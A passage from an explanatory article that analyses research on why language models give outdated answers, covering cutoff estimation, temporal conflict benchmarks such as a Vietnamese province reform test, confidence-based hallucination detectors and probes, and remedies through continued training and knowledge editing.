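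Eight models chose among the three verdicts for each of the 512 questions. They picked the outdated verdict in 32.0% to 40.6% of their answers, which Vladika and colleagues interpret as evidence that all eight had memorized outdated knowledge.

A model that knew no medicine and guessed evenly would pick the outdated verdict 33.3% of the time. With 512 questions, chance would usually put that share between 29% and 37%. Only DeepSeek-V3 (40.6%), GPT-4o (39.4%) and Mistral 24B (38.7%) are clearly above that range. OLMo 2 and Llama 3.3 are slightly below 33.3%, and both scored better against the new verdicts than the old ones.

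Even the three higher results may reflect a cautious habit of answering "not enough information" rather than knowledge of old reviews. That was the outdated verdict for 237 of the 512 questions, but the current verdict for only 160. A model that always gave this answer would match the outdated verdict 46% of the time, more often than any model in the study, without remembering a single review.

The better evidence in the study comes from the models' explanations. Vladika and colleagues read a large number of them and found that reliance on outdated references was the most common reason for a wrong verdict. Models often cited reviews that were many years old. A model that was only guessing among the three verdicts would be unlikely to name a specific review from 2011, so such a citation suggests that the verdict is outdated, as a start date does for a footballer's club. The paper doesn't report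 how many wrong verdicts came with such a citation, so we can't calculate a rate from this evidence.

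## Why a model gives an old answer

A list of past answers with their dates shows that "Juventus" is outdated, but it doesn't show whether the model never learned the newer answer or learned it but still gives the old one. To tell these causes apart, a researcher needs to know when the training data end and whether the model can produce the newer answer at all.

### Estimating a cutoff from a model's answers

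In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) estimate a model's cutoff by asking it about dated news events. They sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, had the model DeepSeek-V3 draft some 8,400 questions, and kept the 1,713 whose answers they judged unpredictable before the event. They accepted a question about the date the actor Adan Canto died but rejected one about the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021, because the holiday is always on 5 May.

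Each model answers all the questions, with the instruction to write "I don't know" rather than speculate. DeepSeek-V3 scores every answer from 0 to 2 for agreement with the reference answer, and a separate pass counts refusals. The researchers then put the scores in order of event date and run an algorithm called PELT, which divides the sequence into segments. It looks for the division that minimizes

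spread of the scores around each segment's average + penalty × number of breaks

Every extra break improves the fit, so without the penalty the algorithm would keep adding them. With it, a break appears only where the average score changes enough to be worth the cost. A sharp drop suggests that the training data thin out or stop there. These are the results for five models from 2024 and 2025:

| Model | Cutoff stated by the developer | Cutoff stated by the model | Breaks in the scores |
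|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

Refusals complicate the estimate, because developers can train a model to decline questions about events after a certain date even if its training data extend past that date. Grok-4 refused 6.5% of the questions before its first break and 77% after its last. gpt-oss-120b refused only 32% after its break, but it scored an average of 0.19 out of 2 on the questions there, so it often gave wrong answers instead.

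Pęzik and colleagues suggest that early breaks, like Claude Sonnet 4's in February 2023, may mark the end of one training phase. But in their table, 13 of the 35 models, from nine developers, have a break in that month, and nine companies are unlikely to have ended a training phase at the same time. A change in the questions, or in the amount of web text about the news, would better explain the coincidence. The last breaks are better evidence of a cutoff because they fall at different times for different models, often within about three months of the date the developer gives.

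The automatic grader can also make mistakes. A model asked when the boxer George Foreman died might answer that he is still alive as of 2025. He died in March of that year, but Pęzik and colleagues warn that the grader could give this outdated answer a high score. A large drop in scores would still be visible despite a few such errors.

Researchers who can see a model's word probabilities can also estimate its training cutoff from verb tense. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, give a model the words "In 1960 there" and check whether "was" or "is" is more likely to come next. They repeat this for other years and take the first year in which present and future verbs become more likely than past ones. For 13 models without chat training, this estimate was off by about ten months on average. An older method, which measures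 how well a model predicts dated text, was off by 2.7 years.

Even a model whose data end well after a change may have missed it, so a researcher also has to test the fact itself.

### Wrong without the knowledge, or wrong despite it

*Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) draws a similar distinction for hallucinations. The researchers tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on trivia and search questions. They collected six answers to each question, one made of the model's most likely words and five generated with some randomness. They concluded that the model lacked the knowledge if no answer was correct and had it if all six were, and they excluded questions with a mix of correct and incorrect answers.

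They then changed the prompt and asked the known questions again. Between 4% and 24% of the answers were now wrong, and the rates were highest when the prompt included examples of wrong answers. Even a request for factual and precise answers could cause an error. Llama 3.1 8B had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but with this request it answered "Arctic fox".

A prompt can help a model use what it has learned, but it can't supply a missing fact. When Simhi and colleagues prompted the models to be factual regardless of any problems in the text, the instruction corrected 9% to 51% of the errors on known questions but only 1% to 3% of those on unknown ones.

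Strong models now seem to store nearly all well-documented facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could supply 95% to 98% of the facts when given the article text that preceded each one. For 25% to 33% of the facts, however, they failed to answer ordinary questions reliably when not using step-by-step reasoning.

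Calderon and colleagues used only facts that do not change, so their results contain no outdated answers. When a fact has changed, the correct answer competes with the previously correct one, which thousands of old documents repeat.

### How Hossain and colleagues define a conflict

Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, introduced the term "parametric temporal conflict" and defined it in two parts:

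*P*(old answer | plain question) > *P*(new answer | plain question)

*P*(new answer | dated question) ≫ *P*(old answer | dated question)

The model scores the old answer higher if the question has no date, and scores the new answer much higher if the question gives a date when the new answer was correct. For the counts, the new answer only has to score higher on the dated question, by any margin.

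The researchers took 8,746 changes of office-holder between 2010 and 2024 from Wikidata. The posts were head of state, head of government, chief executive, chairperson and head coach. In one record, Antonio Conte replaces Luciano Spalletti as head coach of Inter Milan. The plain question would be "Who is the head coach of Inter Milan?", and a dated one "As of 2020, who was the head coach of Inter Milan?" The researchers calculated how probable each of the two names was as a continuation, rather than having the models write an answer. They averaged the log probability over each name's tokens (the words or parts of words that a model processes) so that long names were not at a disadvantage.

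A filter is supposed to remove changes that the model never learned. It keeps a record only if the new name's average log-probability after the dated question is at least −3, which corresponds to about 5% per token. Four open models, none of them with chat training, gave these results:

| Model | Records kept | In conflict, among those kept | New answer restored by a date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 28.2% | 4.1% | 61.4% |
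| Qwen-2.5-7B | 39.8% | 7.1% | 78.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.6% | 8.5% | 79.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.1% | 10.3% | 80.5% |

A record counts as a conflict only if a dated question has already reversed the model's preference, so the last column just shows that a second way of giving the date, such as putting "In 2020:" before the plain question, usually has the same effect. An instruction to give the current, most up-to-date fact restored the new answer in only 15% to 42% of the conflicts.

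### Would a model that knows neither name look the same?

Because the score compares only two names, a model that had never connected either person with the post would favour the old name about half the time. The four models favoured it in 53.0% to 54.4% of all records. With 8,746 records, chance alone would rarely take that share above 51%, so the tilt towards the old name is real but small. A model that firmly knew one name in every record could also produce this share, so it does not prove that the models knew neither name.

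Changes in the wrong direction are more informative. A date from Conte's time at Inter should not make a model switch from Conte to Spalletti. Hossain and colleagues do not report how often this happened, but it follows from the shares they do report. Llama favoured the new name in 46.0% of the plain questions and 50.5% of the dated ones, a net gain of 4.5 points. Since 7.3% of the records switched from old to new, about 2.8% must have switched from new to old. The same calculation for all four models, before the filter, gives:

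| Model | Old to new | New to old | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 2.4% | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3.6% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 6.0% | 2.3% | 3.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.3% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

If random switches are equally common in both directions, about a fifth of the smallest model's apparent conflicts are real, compared with about 60% for the other models.

The filter should remove some of this noise, but it is lenient. Suppose a name has two tokens, and the model gives the first name a probability of 0.3% and the surname 90% once the first name is there. The geometric mean is about 5% per token, so the record passes, although the model would produce the full name less than three times in a thousand. A model can easily complete a famous name without connecting it to the right post. Simhi and colleagues require six correct written answers, which is much stricter.

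When Hossain and colleagues asked the plain question and let the models write freely, the replies usually contained neither the old name nor the new one. On 32 to 87 conflict records per model, the old name appeared in 0% to 10% of the replies and the new name in 0% to 21%. Many replies named someone else or no one. One, for example, said that the head of state of Sri Lanka is the President. Models without chat training often continue a question badly, so these replies don't show that the models lacked the facts. But they do mean that the rates of 4.1% to 10.3% don't measure how often the models give outdated answers.

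Still, some of the conflicts are probably real. Mistral and Llama shared 193 conflict records, while independent noise would produce about 38. The pattern over time also makes sense. In the three larger models, conflicts were most common for changes in 2020 and 2021, and Llama, which has the latest cutoff, also had many from 2022 to 2024. The training data would have included the new holders of those posts, but in far fewer documents than their predecessors. Hossain and colleagues suggest that this difference in exposure causes the conflict, but they did not count how often each name appears in the training data.

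### Vietnam's new provinces

A stronger test requires the model to write the newer answer. *ViAdminShift* does this with Vietnam's administrative reform of 1 July 2025, which reduced the country's 63 provinces to 34, abolished all 696 districts, and replaced 10,035 wards and communes with 3,321. Hòa Hiệp commune, for example, was in Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu province and is now in Ho Chi Minh City. Official tables list every change, so there is little doubt about the correct answers.

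The researchers asked 67 models which province a ward is in, using old addresses and three versions of each question:

- a plain question;
- the same question after "As of", with a month and year after the reform;
- the same question after "After the 2025 reorganization of administrative units".

The main test uses wards whose province became part of one with a different name. The reform counts as part of a model's knowledge if the model gives only the new province for at least half of these wards when the question mentions the reform. Twenty models met this criterion. Three others returned too many empty replies to judge, so the true number may be higher.

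Fourteen of the 20 models gave only the new province for at most 11% of the plain questions. The best results were 55% for Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B, 52% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 51% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Adding only a date raised six models to 100% but helped others less. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash went from about 0% to 45%, and to 68% when the question named the reform. A reader of a benchmark that asked only the plain question would conclude that this model had no information about the reform.

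Requiring an answer to give only the new province is a demanding standard. Claude Fable 5.1 met it for 2% of the plain questions, but 86% of its answers mentioned the new province. It usually gave the old province first and then explained the change. Readers learn the current fact from that explanation, whereas those given only the old province have no warning that it is out of date.

The models that failed the test illustrate the other cause, which is that a model may not have learned the new answer. Of the 26 models that the researchers ran on their own or rented machines, 25 gave the new province for at most 5% of the wards, whichever version of the question they received. In a separate test without documents, seven small models answered 73% to 91% of the questions correctly when neither the ward nor the province had changed. When both had changed, they answered 0% to 1% correctly, and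 88% to 95% of their answers described the old map. They may have repeated names from the question rather than recalled any geography, but their answers gave no evidence that they had learned the new map.

Of 13 Claude releases, the four oldest did not know about the reform. The nine later ones did, but seven of them gave the new province alone for at most 10% of the plain questions. Newer training data had supplied the facts without making them the usual answer. The researchers suggest this is because there is much more old text about the provinces than new text, though they did not measure the amounts.

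### Clues in the question

A question that mentions a reform reveals that something changed. A model that has no information about the merger could guess a neighbouring province and sometimes be right. This seems to have happened with MiniMax-M3, whose score rose from 0% to 43% when the question named the reform, though it still failed the test. When the question gave only a date, MiniMax-M3 and two other models with similar jumps each scored 8% or less. A correct answer to a question with only a date is therefore better evidence that the model already had the new answer.

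Even a date can hint at a change, so *ViAdminShift* also tests models on wards whose province kept its name, either because the reform left it alone or the merged province took that name. A model that only reacts to the hint would start naming a different province for these wards too. Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 did this, and their accuracy on these wards fell by 18 to 21 points. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GPT-6 and the Claude Sonnet, Opus and Fable models that had knowledge of the reform, neither kind of clue changed the results for these wards by more than 3 points. Their improvement on wards that now belong to a differently named province is therefore good evidence of knowledge that the plain question had not brought out.

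The plain question may contain a clue to the old answer, because it uses an old address. "Which province is Hòa Hiệp commune, Xuyên Mộc district, Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu in?" names a district and a province that no longer exist. One could reasonably read it as a question about the old boundaries, and a model can copy the old answer, Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu, from the question.

The researchers tested this in two ways, first by removing the province from the address. Nineteen of the 20 models, including at least five of the six that had done better with the full address, then gave only the new province for at most 11% of the wards. The models were therefore recalling the old province rather than copying it from the address. Including the old province's name may even have helped some of them recall the merger.

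The shortened address still contained an abolished district, so the researchers also asked about wards by their new names, without a district. For 120 names that had also existed before the reform, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gave the old province 82% of the time and Claude Haiku 5.5 49% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 had given only the old province for 85% to 96% of the shortened old addresses, but when asked by new name, they gave the new province first in 85% to 93% of their answers and the old one alone in at most 1%.

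For Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, then, the old address prompts the old answer, and it would be unfair to call all of those answers failures. DeepSeek and Haiku seem to answer from the old map more generally. But a name that appears on both maps is ambiguous, so even in this test the question could be about the old ward.

A further check separated the effect of a date's meaning from the effect of adding words. On the shortened addresses, an irrelevant prefix raised the share of answers that gave the new province alone by at most 5 points. The word "currently" worked as well as a date for Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, which then gave the new province first in 92% to 100% of their answers. On the full addresses, however, the irrelevant prefix raised Opus 5.5 from 65% to 92% by the same measure, so part of the improvement there was unrelated to time.

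### Where the date appears

Many chat services put today's date in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's question. This often fails to get the model to give the newer answer. *ViAdminShift* tested 12 models with today's date in the system prompt and step-by-step reasoning turned off. Ten still gave only the old province for 68% to 100% of the wards. Results were little better when the date came from an earlier turn of the conversation or from a calendar tool, with 69% to 99% of answers still using the old provinces.

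Putting "as of" and the date in the question usually worked better than putting today's date in the system prompt. It reduced GPT-6's old-only answers by a further 74 points. With reasoning turned on, it eliminated them in seven of eight models. The researchers planned these experiments after seeing the first results, and most used 80 wards and a single run. Repeated runs of some questions differed by up to 10 points, so small differences between models mean little.

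Van Adrichem and colleagues found a similar mismatch between the date a model states and the date its other words imply. They prompted a one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 with a current year between 1900 and 2250. The model repeated the year correctly in 94.6% of cases, but its verb tense matched the year in only 1.7%. The larger Qwen3.5-27B always repeated the year correctly, and its tense matched in 53.3% of cases. A model may therefore repeat a date correctly without using it as the present when it recalls facts. This would explain why a system prompt often fails, although the study tested verb tense and not facts.

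Muse-Glimmer is an exception. Its chat template, the fixed text that the software wraps around every conversation, states the model's cutoff and today's date. With the template intact, the model gave only the new province for 55% of the plain questions. When the researchers removed the two dates, it gave only the new province for 9% and only the old one for 89%. Someone who compared the two versions without knowing about the template could easily think that the one with the dates had newer training data.

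### When old and new documents disagree

The researchers also gave some models short passages about the provinces, taken from Wikipedia or written from the official tables. With only a current passage, the seven small models that didn't know about the reform gave outdated answers to between 2% and 19% of the questions. Adding an old passage from the same kind of source raised the share to between 14% and 30%. Including each passage's date lowered it by at most 4 percentage points.

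When given both passages, five models that knew about the reform gave outdated answers to at most 5% of the same questions. Some of these models had almost always given the old province when asked without documents, so knowledge that a model doesn't show in answering a plain question may still help it choose between documents. The comparison can't establish this, because the five models also differed from the other seven in size or developer. The results also depended on the passages. When the current passage came from Wikipedia and the old one from the researchers' template, the small models gave outdated answers to 32–62% of the questions, and the five better-informed models to 1–16%.

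## Why confidence-based detectors miss outdated answers

To label an answer as outdated, a benchmark needs a dated list of answers that someone keeps up to date. A hallucination detector works without such a list. It estimates how likely an answer is to be wrong using signals from the model, most of which reflect uncertainty. A model may recall an old fact without being uncertain, so the detector can miss that the answer is outdated.

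### Three kinds of detector

Token entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. If the *i*-th token has probability *p*ᵢ, then

entropy = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

Suppose a model gives "Juventus" a probability of 90% and two other clubs 5% each. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.39. If it instead gives five clubs 20% each, the entropy is 1.61, and a detector would flag the answer. But a model that gives 90% to "Al-Nassr" and 5% each to two others also has an entropy of 0.39, because the formula uses only the probabilities, not the names.

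Token entropy can also be high when a model consistently gives the same answer but varies the wording. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, address this by sampling ten answers and grouping those that imply each other, so "Juventus" and "He plays for Juventus" go into one group. Semantic entropy is the entropy over the groups.

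Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy was higher for a random wrong answer than for a random correct one 79% of the time on average (an AUROC of 0.79), compared with 69% for ordinary entropy and 50% for guessing.

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect confabulations, which they define as wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They warn that it does not suit errors that a model has learned from its training data and repeats consistently. If all ten sampled answers are "Juventus", the semantic entropy is zero.

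The third kind of detector is a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's hidden state. Researchers record the hidden state *h* for many questions, mark each answer right or wrong, and fit weights *w* and a constant *b* so that

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*))

is high for wrong answers and low for right ones. A probe can use information that never reaches the model's output, but its accuracy alone doesn't reveal what that information is.

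### Recall looks similar for right and wrong answers

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that probes mainly detect whether a model is recalling something about the subject, not whether the answer is true. A model that strongly links Barack Obama with Chicago may wrongly say he was born there by recalling that link. If asked where an obscure person was born, it may name a city without recalling anything about that person.

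To separate these two kinds of error in LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B, they blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much its output probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error "associated" with the subject, and otherwise "unassociated". They then tested how well several detectors could tell each kind of error from correct answers. These are the AUROCs for LLaMA:

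| Detector | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Page views contain no information from the model, but they identified unassociated errors about as well as the model's own probabilities did. Most of these errors concern little-known subjects, so a detector can do well on them by recognizing that a subject is obscure.

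The columns differ partly because an associated error must, by definition, depend on the subject more than the average correct answer does. Cheang and colleagues did not test outdated answers. But the outdated answer "Juventus" is strongly associated with Ronaldo, and a model learned the link from text that was true at the time, so it is probably at least as hard to detect as the Obama error.

### Five knowledge states

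Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, tested detectors on facts that change over time. They claim that no existing method can detect outdated answers, because models represent change separately from correctness and uncertainty.

The dataset has 3,511 questions about 1,342 facts, and each question names a year from 2010 to 2026. The facts concern heads of government, head coaches, chairpersons and company owners, with dates from an April 2026 copy of Wikidata. The six chat models have 2 to 9 billion parameters and cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024.

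A fact counts as changed if the correct holder for the year in the question took over after the model's cutoff. A program then compares the reply with the timeline and assigns one of five states. The examples are for Llama-2, whose cutoff is September 2022:

| State | Changed since the cutoff? | Model's answer | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | No | The correct holder | Head of the Bank of England in 2014: Carney |
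| Anachronism | No | Someone who had left before the cutoff | Owner of Dynabook in 2020: Toshiba (correct: Sharp) |
| Stale recall | Yes | Someone who had left before the cutoff | Coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026: Tuchel (correct: Luis Enrique) |
| Obsolete-current | Yes | The holder at the cutoff | Governor of Pennsylvania in 2024: Wolf (correct: Shapiro) |
| Confabulation | Yes | A name not on the timeline | Coach of NK Lokomotiva in 2026: Bilić (correct: Jelavić) |

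The name "stale recall" is misleading. The main text describes it as naming a holder who was correct during training, which sounds like the person in office at the cutoff, but the rules in the appendix put that person in "obsolete-current". For Llama-2, Thomas Tuchel is stale recall because he had left Paris in December 2020, well before the cutoff. Tom Wolf is obsolete-current because he was still governor at the cutoff. For a model with data up to December 2020, "Juventus" would be obsolete-current and "Real Madrid" would be stale recall.

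The paper's main results for stale answers therefore leave out the most familiar kind, in which a model gives the newest answer it could have learned. Llama-2 gave 165 such answers, nearly as many as its 190 stale recalls.

### Changed facts and wrong answers

Elbadry and colleagues tested 11 existing detectors on separating changed facts from unchanged ones. Averaged over the six models, the detectors' AUROCs ranged from 0.49 to 0.57. Token entropy scored 0.53, semantic entropy 0.54 and SAPLMA, a probe trained on correctness, 0.53. Their own linear probe, trained on whether the fact had changed, scored 0.83 to 0.95, depending on the model. When they trained SAPLMA's classifier on that label too, its average rose to 0.82, so most of the advantage comes from the label rather than the probe's design.

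But this task differs from detecting outdated answers. Even for unchanged facts, the models answered only 8% to 24% of the questions correctly in the full dataset. Most of the other replies fall into a sixth category, which the researchers used to balance the training data but did not analyze separately.

This limits how well even a perfect error detector could do. Suppose it gives every wrong answer a score of 1 and every correct answer 0, and that models always get changed facts wrong. If *s* is the share of unchanged facts answered correctly, a random changed fact gets a higher score than a random unchanged one with probability *s*, and the scores tie otherwise. A tie counts as half, so

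AUROC = *s* + (1 − *s*)/2 = (1 + *s*)/2

With *s* between 8% and 24%, the perfect detector would score only 0.54 to 0.62. The real detectors scored 0.49 to 0.57, which is therefore poor evidence that the detectors cannot recognize wrong answers.

This calculation uses questions about all years, but Elbadry and colleagues scored the detectors only on years after each cutoff. They do not report *s* for those years, but their entropy figures suggest it was also low. Mean entropy was 1.12 for stable-correct answers, 1.99 for stale recall and 2.93 for confabulation. If most replies about unchanged facts had been correct, entropy should have separated the two groups with a score well above 0.53.

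On average, the models were less sure of stale answers than of correct ones, and less sure still when they confabulated. This contradicts the claim that output signals can't distinguish stale answers from correct ones, but the two groups overlap heavily. A filter that rejected answers above the 80th percentile of entropy still let through 55% of stale answers on average, ranging from 37% for Llama-3.1 to 72% for Qwen-2.5. About 31% of stale answers had lower entropy than the median correct answer.

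The paper doesn't specify which answers define the 80th percentile. If it is the 80th percentile of correct answers, so that the filter rejects a fifth of them, these figures imply an AUROC of about 0.64 for telling stale recall from correct answers. That is better than chance but too weak to rely on. This estimate also doesn't cover obsolete-current answers, for which the paper reports no entropy.

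### A separate direction for change

The paper gives a geometric explanation based on its probes, whose weights each define a direction in the space of hidden states. The direction for change is almost at right angles to those for correctness and uncertainty, with cosines of at most 0.14 in absolute value (a right angle has a cosine of zero). This is weak evidence on its own, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly at right angles.

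A better test was to remove the correctness and uncertainty directions from the hidden states and train a new probe to detect whether a fact had changed. This changed the probe's AUROC by at most 0.001, and removing ten directions related to correctness instead of one changed it by little more than 0.01. The probe clearly uses different information. But this is expected if the change and correctness labels are only weakly related, and these models were usually wrong whether or not the fact had changed.

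Another probe separated stale recall from confabulation with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99. This comparison is the closest to outdated versus fabricated answers, and the result is promising, but it is based on few examples. Qwen-2.5 gave only 18 stale recalls in the whole dataset, so the test set, which held a fifth of the facts, would contain about four.

The probe may also be detecting how famous the subject is. In the paper's examples, the stale answer is about Paris Saint-Germain and the confabulated one is about NK Lokomotiva, a much less famous Croatian club. Cheang and colleagues found that page views alone could identify many confabulated answers. A fair test would compare stale and confabulated answers about equally well-known subjects.

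Elbadry and colleagues also traced how much each layer of the model contributed to the score of the chosen name. The pattern across layers was similar for stale and confabulated answers, with correlations of 0.82 to nearly 1. They conclude that the model retrieves both in the same way, which would explain why it can sound equally sure of them. They report no such correlation for correct answers, so these models could produce any name this way.

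The models seem to make little use of the information about change. Removing the direction that separates stale recall from correct answers changed none of 300 replies from Llama-2 and fewer than 10% of those from the other three models tested.

### How could a model detect a change it never read about?

A model trained on data up to September 2022 has no record of what happened in 2023. If a probe can predict from the model's hidden state which offices later changed hands, it must be using something other than a record of those changes.

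A probe could score well just by detecting a year such as 2025 in the question, because a fact can only have changed since the model's cutoff if the question asks about a later year. To control for this, Elbadry and colleagues trained and tested probes only on questions about years after the cutoff. The average AUROC fell by 0.07, and Gemma-2-9B's fell from 0.96 to 0.83.

This control doesn't completely remove the effect of the year. A coach in office in 2022 is more likely to have left by 2026 than by 2023, so the later years still contain more changes. The type of office also matters, because football clubs replace coaches far more often than companies change owners. A change can even be predictable from text written before the cutoff, as in Pennsylvania, where Wolf could not run for a third term in 2022.

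The paper's baselines do not include a classifier that sees only the question, which would show how well such clues work on their own. In Wagner's study of unanswerable questions, such a classifier did well on one of the two datasets.

Giving identical prompts to two models with different cutoffs provides the strongest evidence that the probe's score depends on the model rather than the question. If an office changed hands between the two cutoffs, the fact has changed since the earlier model's cutoff but not since the later model's. Across 12 pairs of models, the earlier model's probe gave the higher score on 97.5% to 99.8% of the questions.

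However, each model had its own probe, trained on labels based on that model's cutoff. Probes that had only learned different threshold years would still get many of these comparisons right. This objection is weakest for Mistral and Llama-3.1, because the study puts their cutoffs only three months apart, in September and December 2023 respectively. The probe for Mistral, the model with the earlier cutoff, still scored higher on 99.2% of 128 questions.

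A second problem, which affects every pair, is that the test probably included facts used to train the probes. The largest comparison uses 985 questions, but a fifth of the dataset is only about 700. A probe with thousands of weights can memorize the labels of its training examples. Repeating the test only on facts not used in training would help, as would training a probe on the later model's hidden states with the earlier model's labels. If that probe did equally well, the information would be coming from the question.

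The labels depend on training cutoffs that may be wrong. The cutoff used for Mistral's model is September 2023, the month Mistral released it, so its training data must have ended earlier. Some facts that the study labels unchanged had probably changed after that data ended.

### Facts that can change

The probe would be useful even if it mostly recognizes what kind of fact is likely to change, and older evidence suggests that models represent this. *MuLan* (Fierro, Garneau et al., 2024) compared changeable facts, such as a footballer's club, with fixed ones, such as a place of birth. A linear probe distinguished them with 74% to 89% accuracy on types of fact that were not in its training data, compared with 60% to 64% for a classifier given only the words of the question templates.

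Models were also less confident about changeable facts. Llama-2 gave the first token of its answer an average probability of 0.28 for these facts, compared with 0.55 for fixed facts with a single answer. But it was much less accurate on the changeable facts, so the lower confidence may reflect difficulty rather than any information about time.

This difference in confidence depends on the dataset. *Temporal Fact Conflicts in LLMs* (Dey, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) reproduced it on MuLan's facts, but on those from DynamicQA, another benchmark, four models were slightly more confident about the changeable facts. Semantic entropy showed no consistent difference. DynamicQA's labels are doubtful because they rely on how often Wikipedia editors changed an entry. More than half of its "temporal" facts had only one more edit than the fixed ones, and that edit could be a correction or a switch to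 a synonym.

*Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (Pletenev, Marina and colleagues, 2025) used questions from real users of a chat assistant and labels from trained linguists. Across 11 models, the correlation between uncertainty and whether an answer can change was only 0.17 to 0.35. Asking a model directly whether the answer changes over time worked better. Llama 3.1 70B reached an F1 of 0.875 this way, compared with 0.637 for random guessing. A small classifier that read only the question reached 0.906.

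That last result suggests a warning system that needs little compute, but its warnings would depend on the question, not the model's answer. It would flag "Which club does Ronaldo play for?" whether the model replied "Juventus" or "Al-Nassr".

A model's hidden state may also contain information about when the model learned something. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov (2026) trained a model on six datasets in sequence, each about different entities. A probe could distinguish entities in the first dataset from those in the last with over 90% accuracy, including entities the probe had not seen before. This makes it more plausible that a probe could detect old knowledge without any record of what replaced it. However, it does not replicate the work by Elbadry and colleagues, because the order of training is different from the date of a fact, and developers usually mix old and new text during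 training.

### Why conflicts are harder to find

Hossain and colleagues also trained a linear probe on hidden states to detect parametric temporal conflict. On subjects absent from its training data, its AUROC was only 0.47 to 0.66. At their chosen threshold, the probe flagged 0.5% to 11% of the questions and detected 3% to 23% of the conflicts.

This is compatible with the 0.83 to 0.95 that Elbadry and colleagues report, because the two probes target nearly opposite cases. A conflict requires the model to have learned the new answer, so the change must normally come before the cutoff, whereas Elbadry and colleagues count only changes after it.

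The conflict probe also had a harder task. Conflicts made up only 2% to 7% of its test records, and many of those were probably random switches between two names, which no probe could predict. The year and the type of office are also less helpful for predicting conflicts, because a conflict depends on which of two names a particular model prefers.

A model with data up to 2024 might still answer "Juventus" when asked which club Ronaldo plays for. He joined Al-Nassr before the cutoff, so Elbadry and colleagues would label the fact unchanged and the answer an anachronism. Under that label, their probe should give the answer a low score, so even a perfect version would not flag it. The probe did give anachronisms low scores on average for all six models. Hossain and colleagues built their probe to detect this kind of error, but it performed little better than chance.

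## Remedies in training, editing and prompting

Confidence-based detectors miss many outdated answers, so developers have good reason to fix the model itself. They can train it on newer text, edit individual facts in its weights, reward it for abstaining, or change the prompt. Each remedy suits a particular failure, and some make other failures worse.

### Newer training data

A model that never learned the current answer can be trained on text published since its cutoff, but that may not be enough. The Claude releases that had learned about Vietnam's reform still tended to name the old provinces.

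Full retraining is expensive, so researchers also study continued training, in which a finished model learns from a smaller set of new documents. *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (Zheng, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on invented events from 2030 to 2035, which no model could have already learned. The main experiment taught 542 facts to three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

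The SYNAPSE method first trains a model on synthetic news articles about new events. The model then learns from pairs of replies to the same question to prefer the new answer over an outdated answer, an invented answer or a needless abstention. Few training methods separate these three failures as clearly. In other pairs, the question asks for something the model cannot know, and the preferred reply is to abstain.

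Models trained with SYNAPSE answered 65% to 79% of the test questions correctly, compared with 54% to 63% when the facts were put in the prompt and only 12% with simpler fine-tuning methods. These accuracy figures count outdated and hallucinated answers alike as wrong, so they don't show how many outdated answers the training removed. Few of the old answers that the new facts had to replace were as widely repeated as "Juventus". Only 0.39% of the subjects appeared together with their old answer in 1,000 or more Wikipedia articles.

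A second experiment replaced 100 real facts with false ones, so the new answers conflicted with what the model had already learned. After training on the replacements alone, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 76% of the new questions that depended on them, but its accuracy on unaffected questions was only 10%, compared with 54% without this training. Adding examples of facts that should stay the same raised accuracy on unaffected questions to 52%, and the replacements still worked.

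Learning new facts can also make a model abstain less. On 258 unanswerable questions, training on the events alone reduced Llama's score from 81% to 69%, although 40% of the new pairs taught abstention. Adding general training examples raised it to 83%. OLMo 3's score fell from 77% to 63% after training on the events alone, and adding the general examples raised it only to 66%.

### Editing single facts

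Knowledge editing tries to change one fact without retraining the whole model. For example, an edit might replace (Cristiano Ronaldo, club, Juventus) with (Cristiano Ronaldo, club, Al-Nassr). A good edit changes the answer however the question is worded and leaves unrelated answers unchanged.

Mousavi and colleagues tested four methods in 2024:

- ROME finds the weights that seem to store a fact and changes them so that the subject leads to the new value.
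- MEMIT makes many such changes at once, spread over several layers.
- SERAC keeps new facts in a separate memory and uses a classifier to decide whether a question matches one.
- IKE puts the new fact in the prompt, along with some examples.

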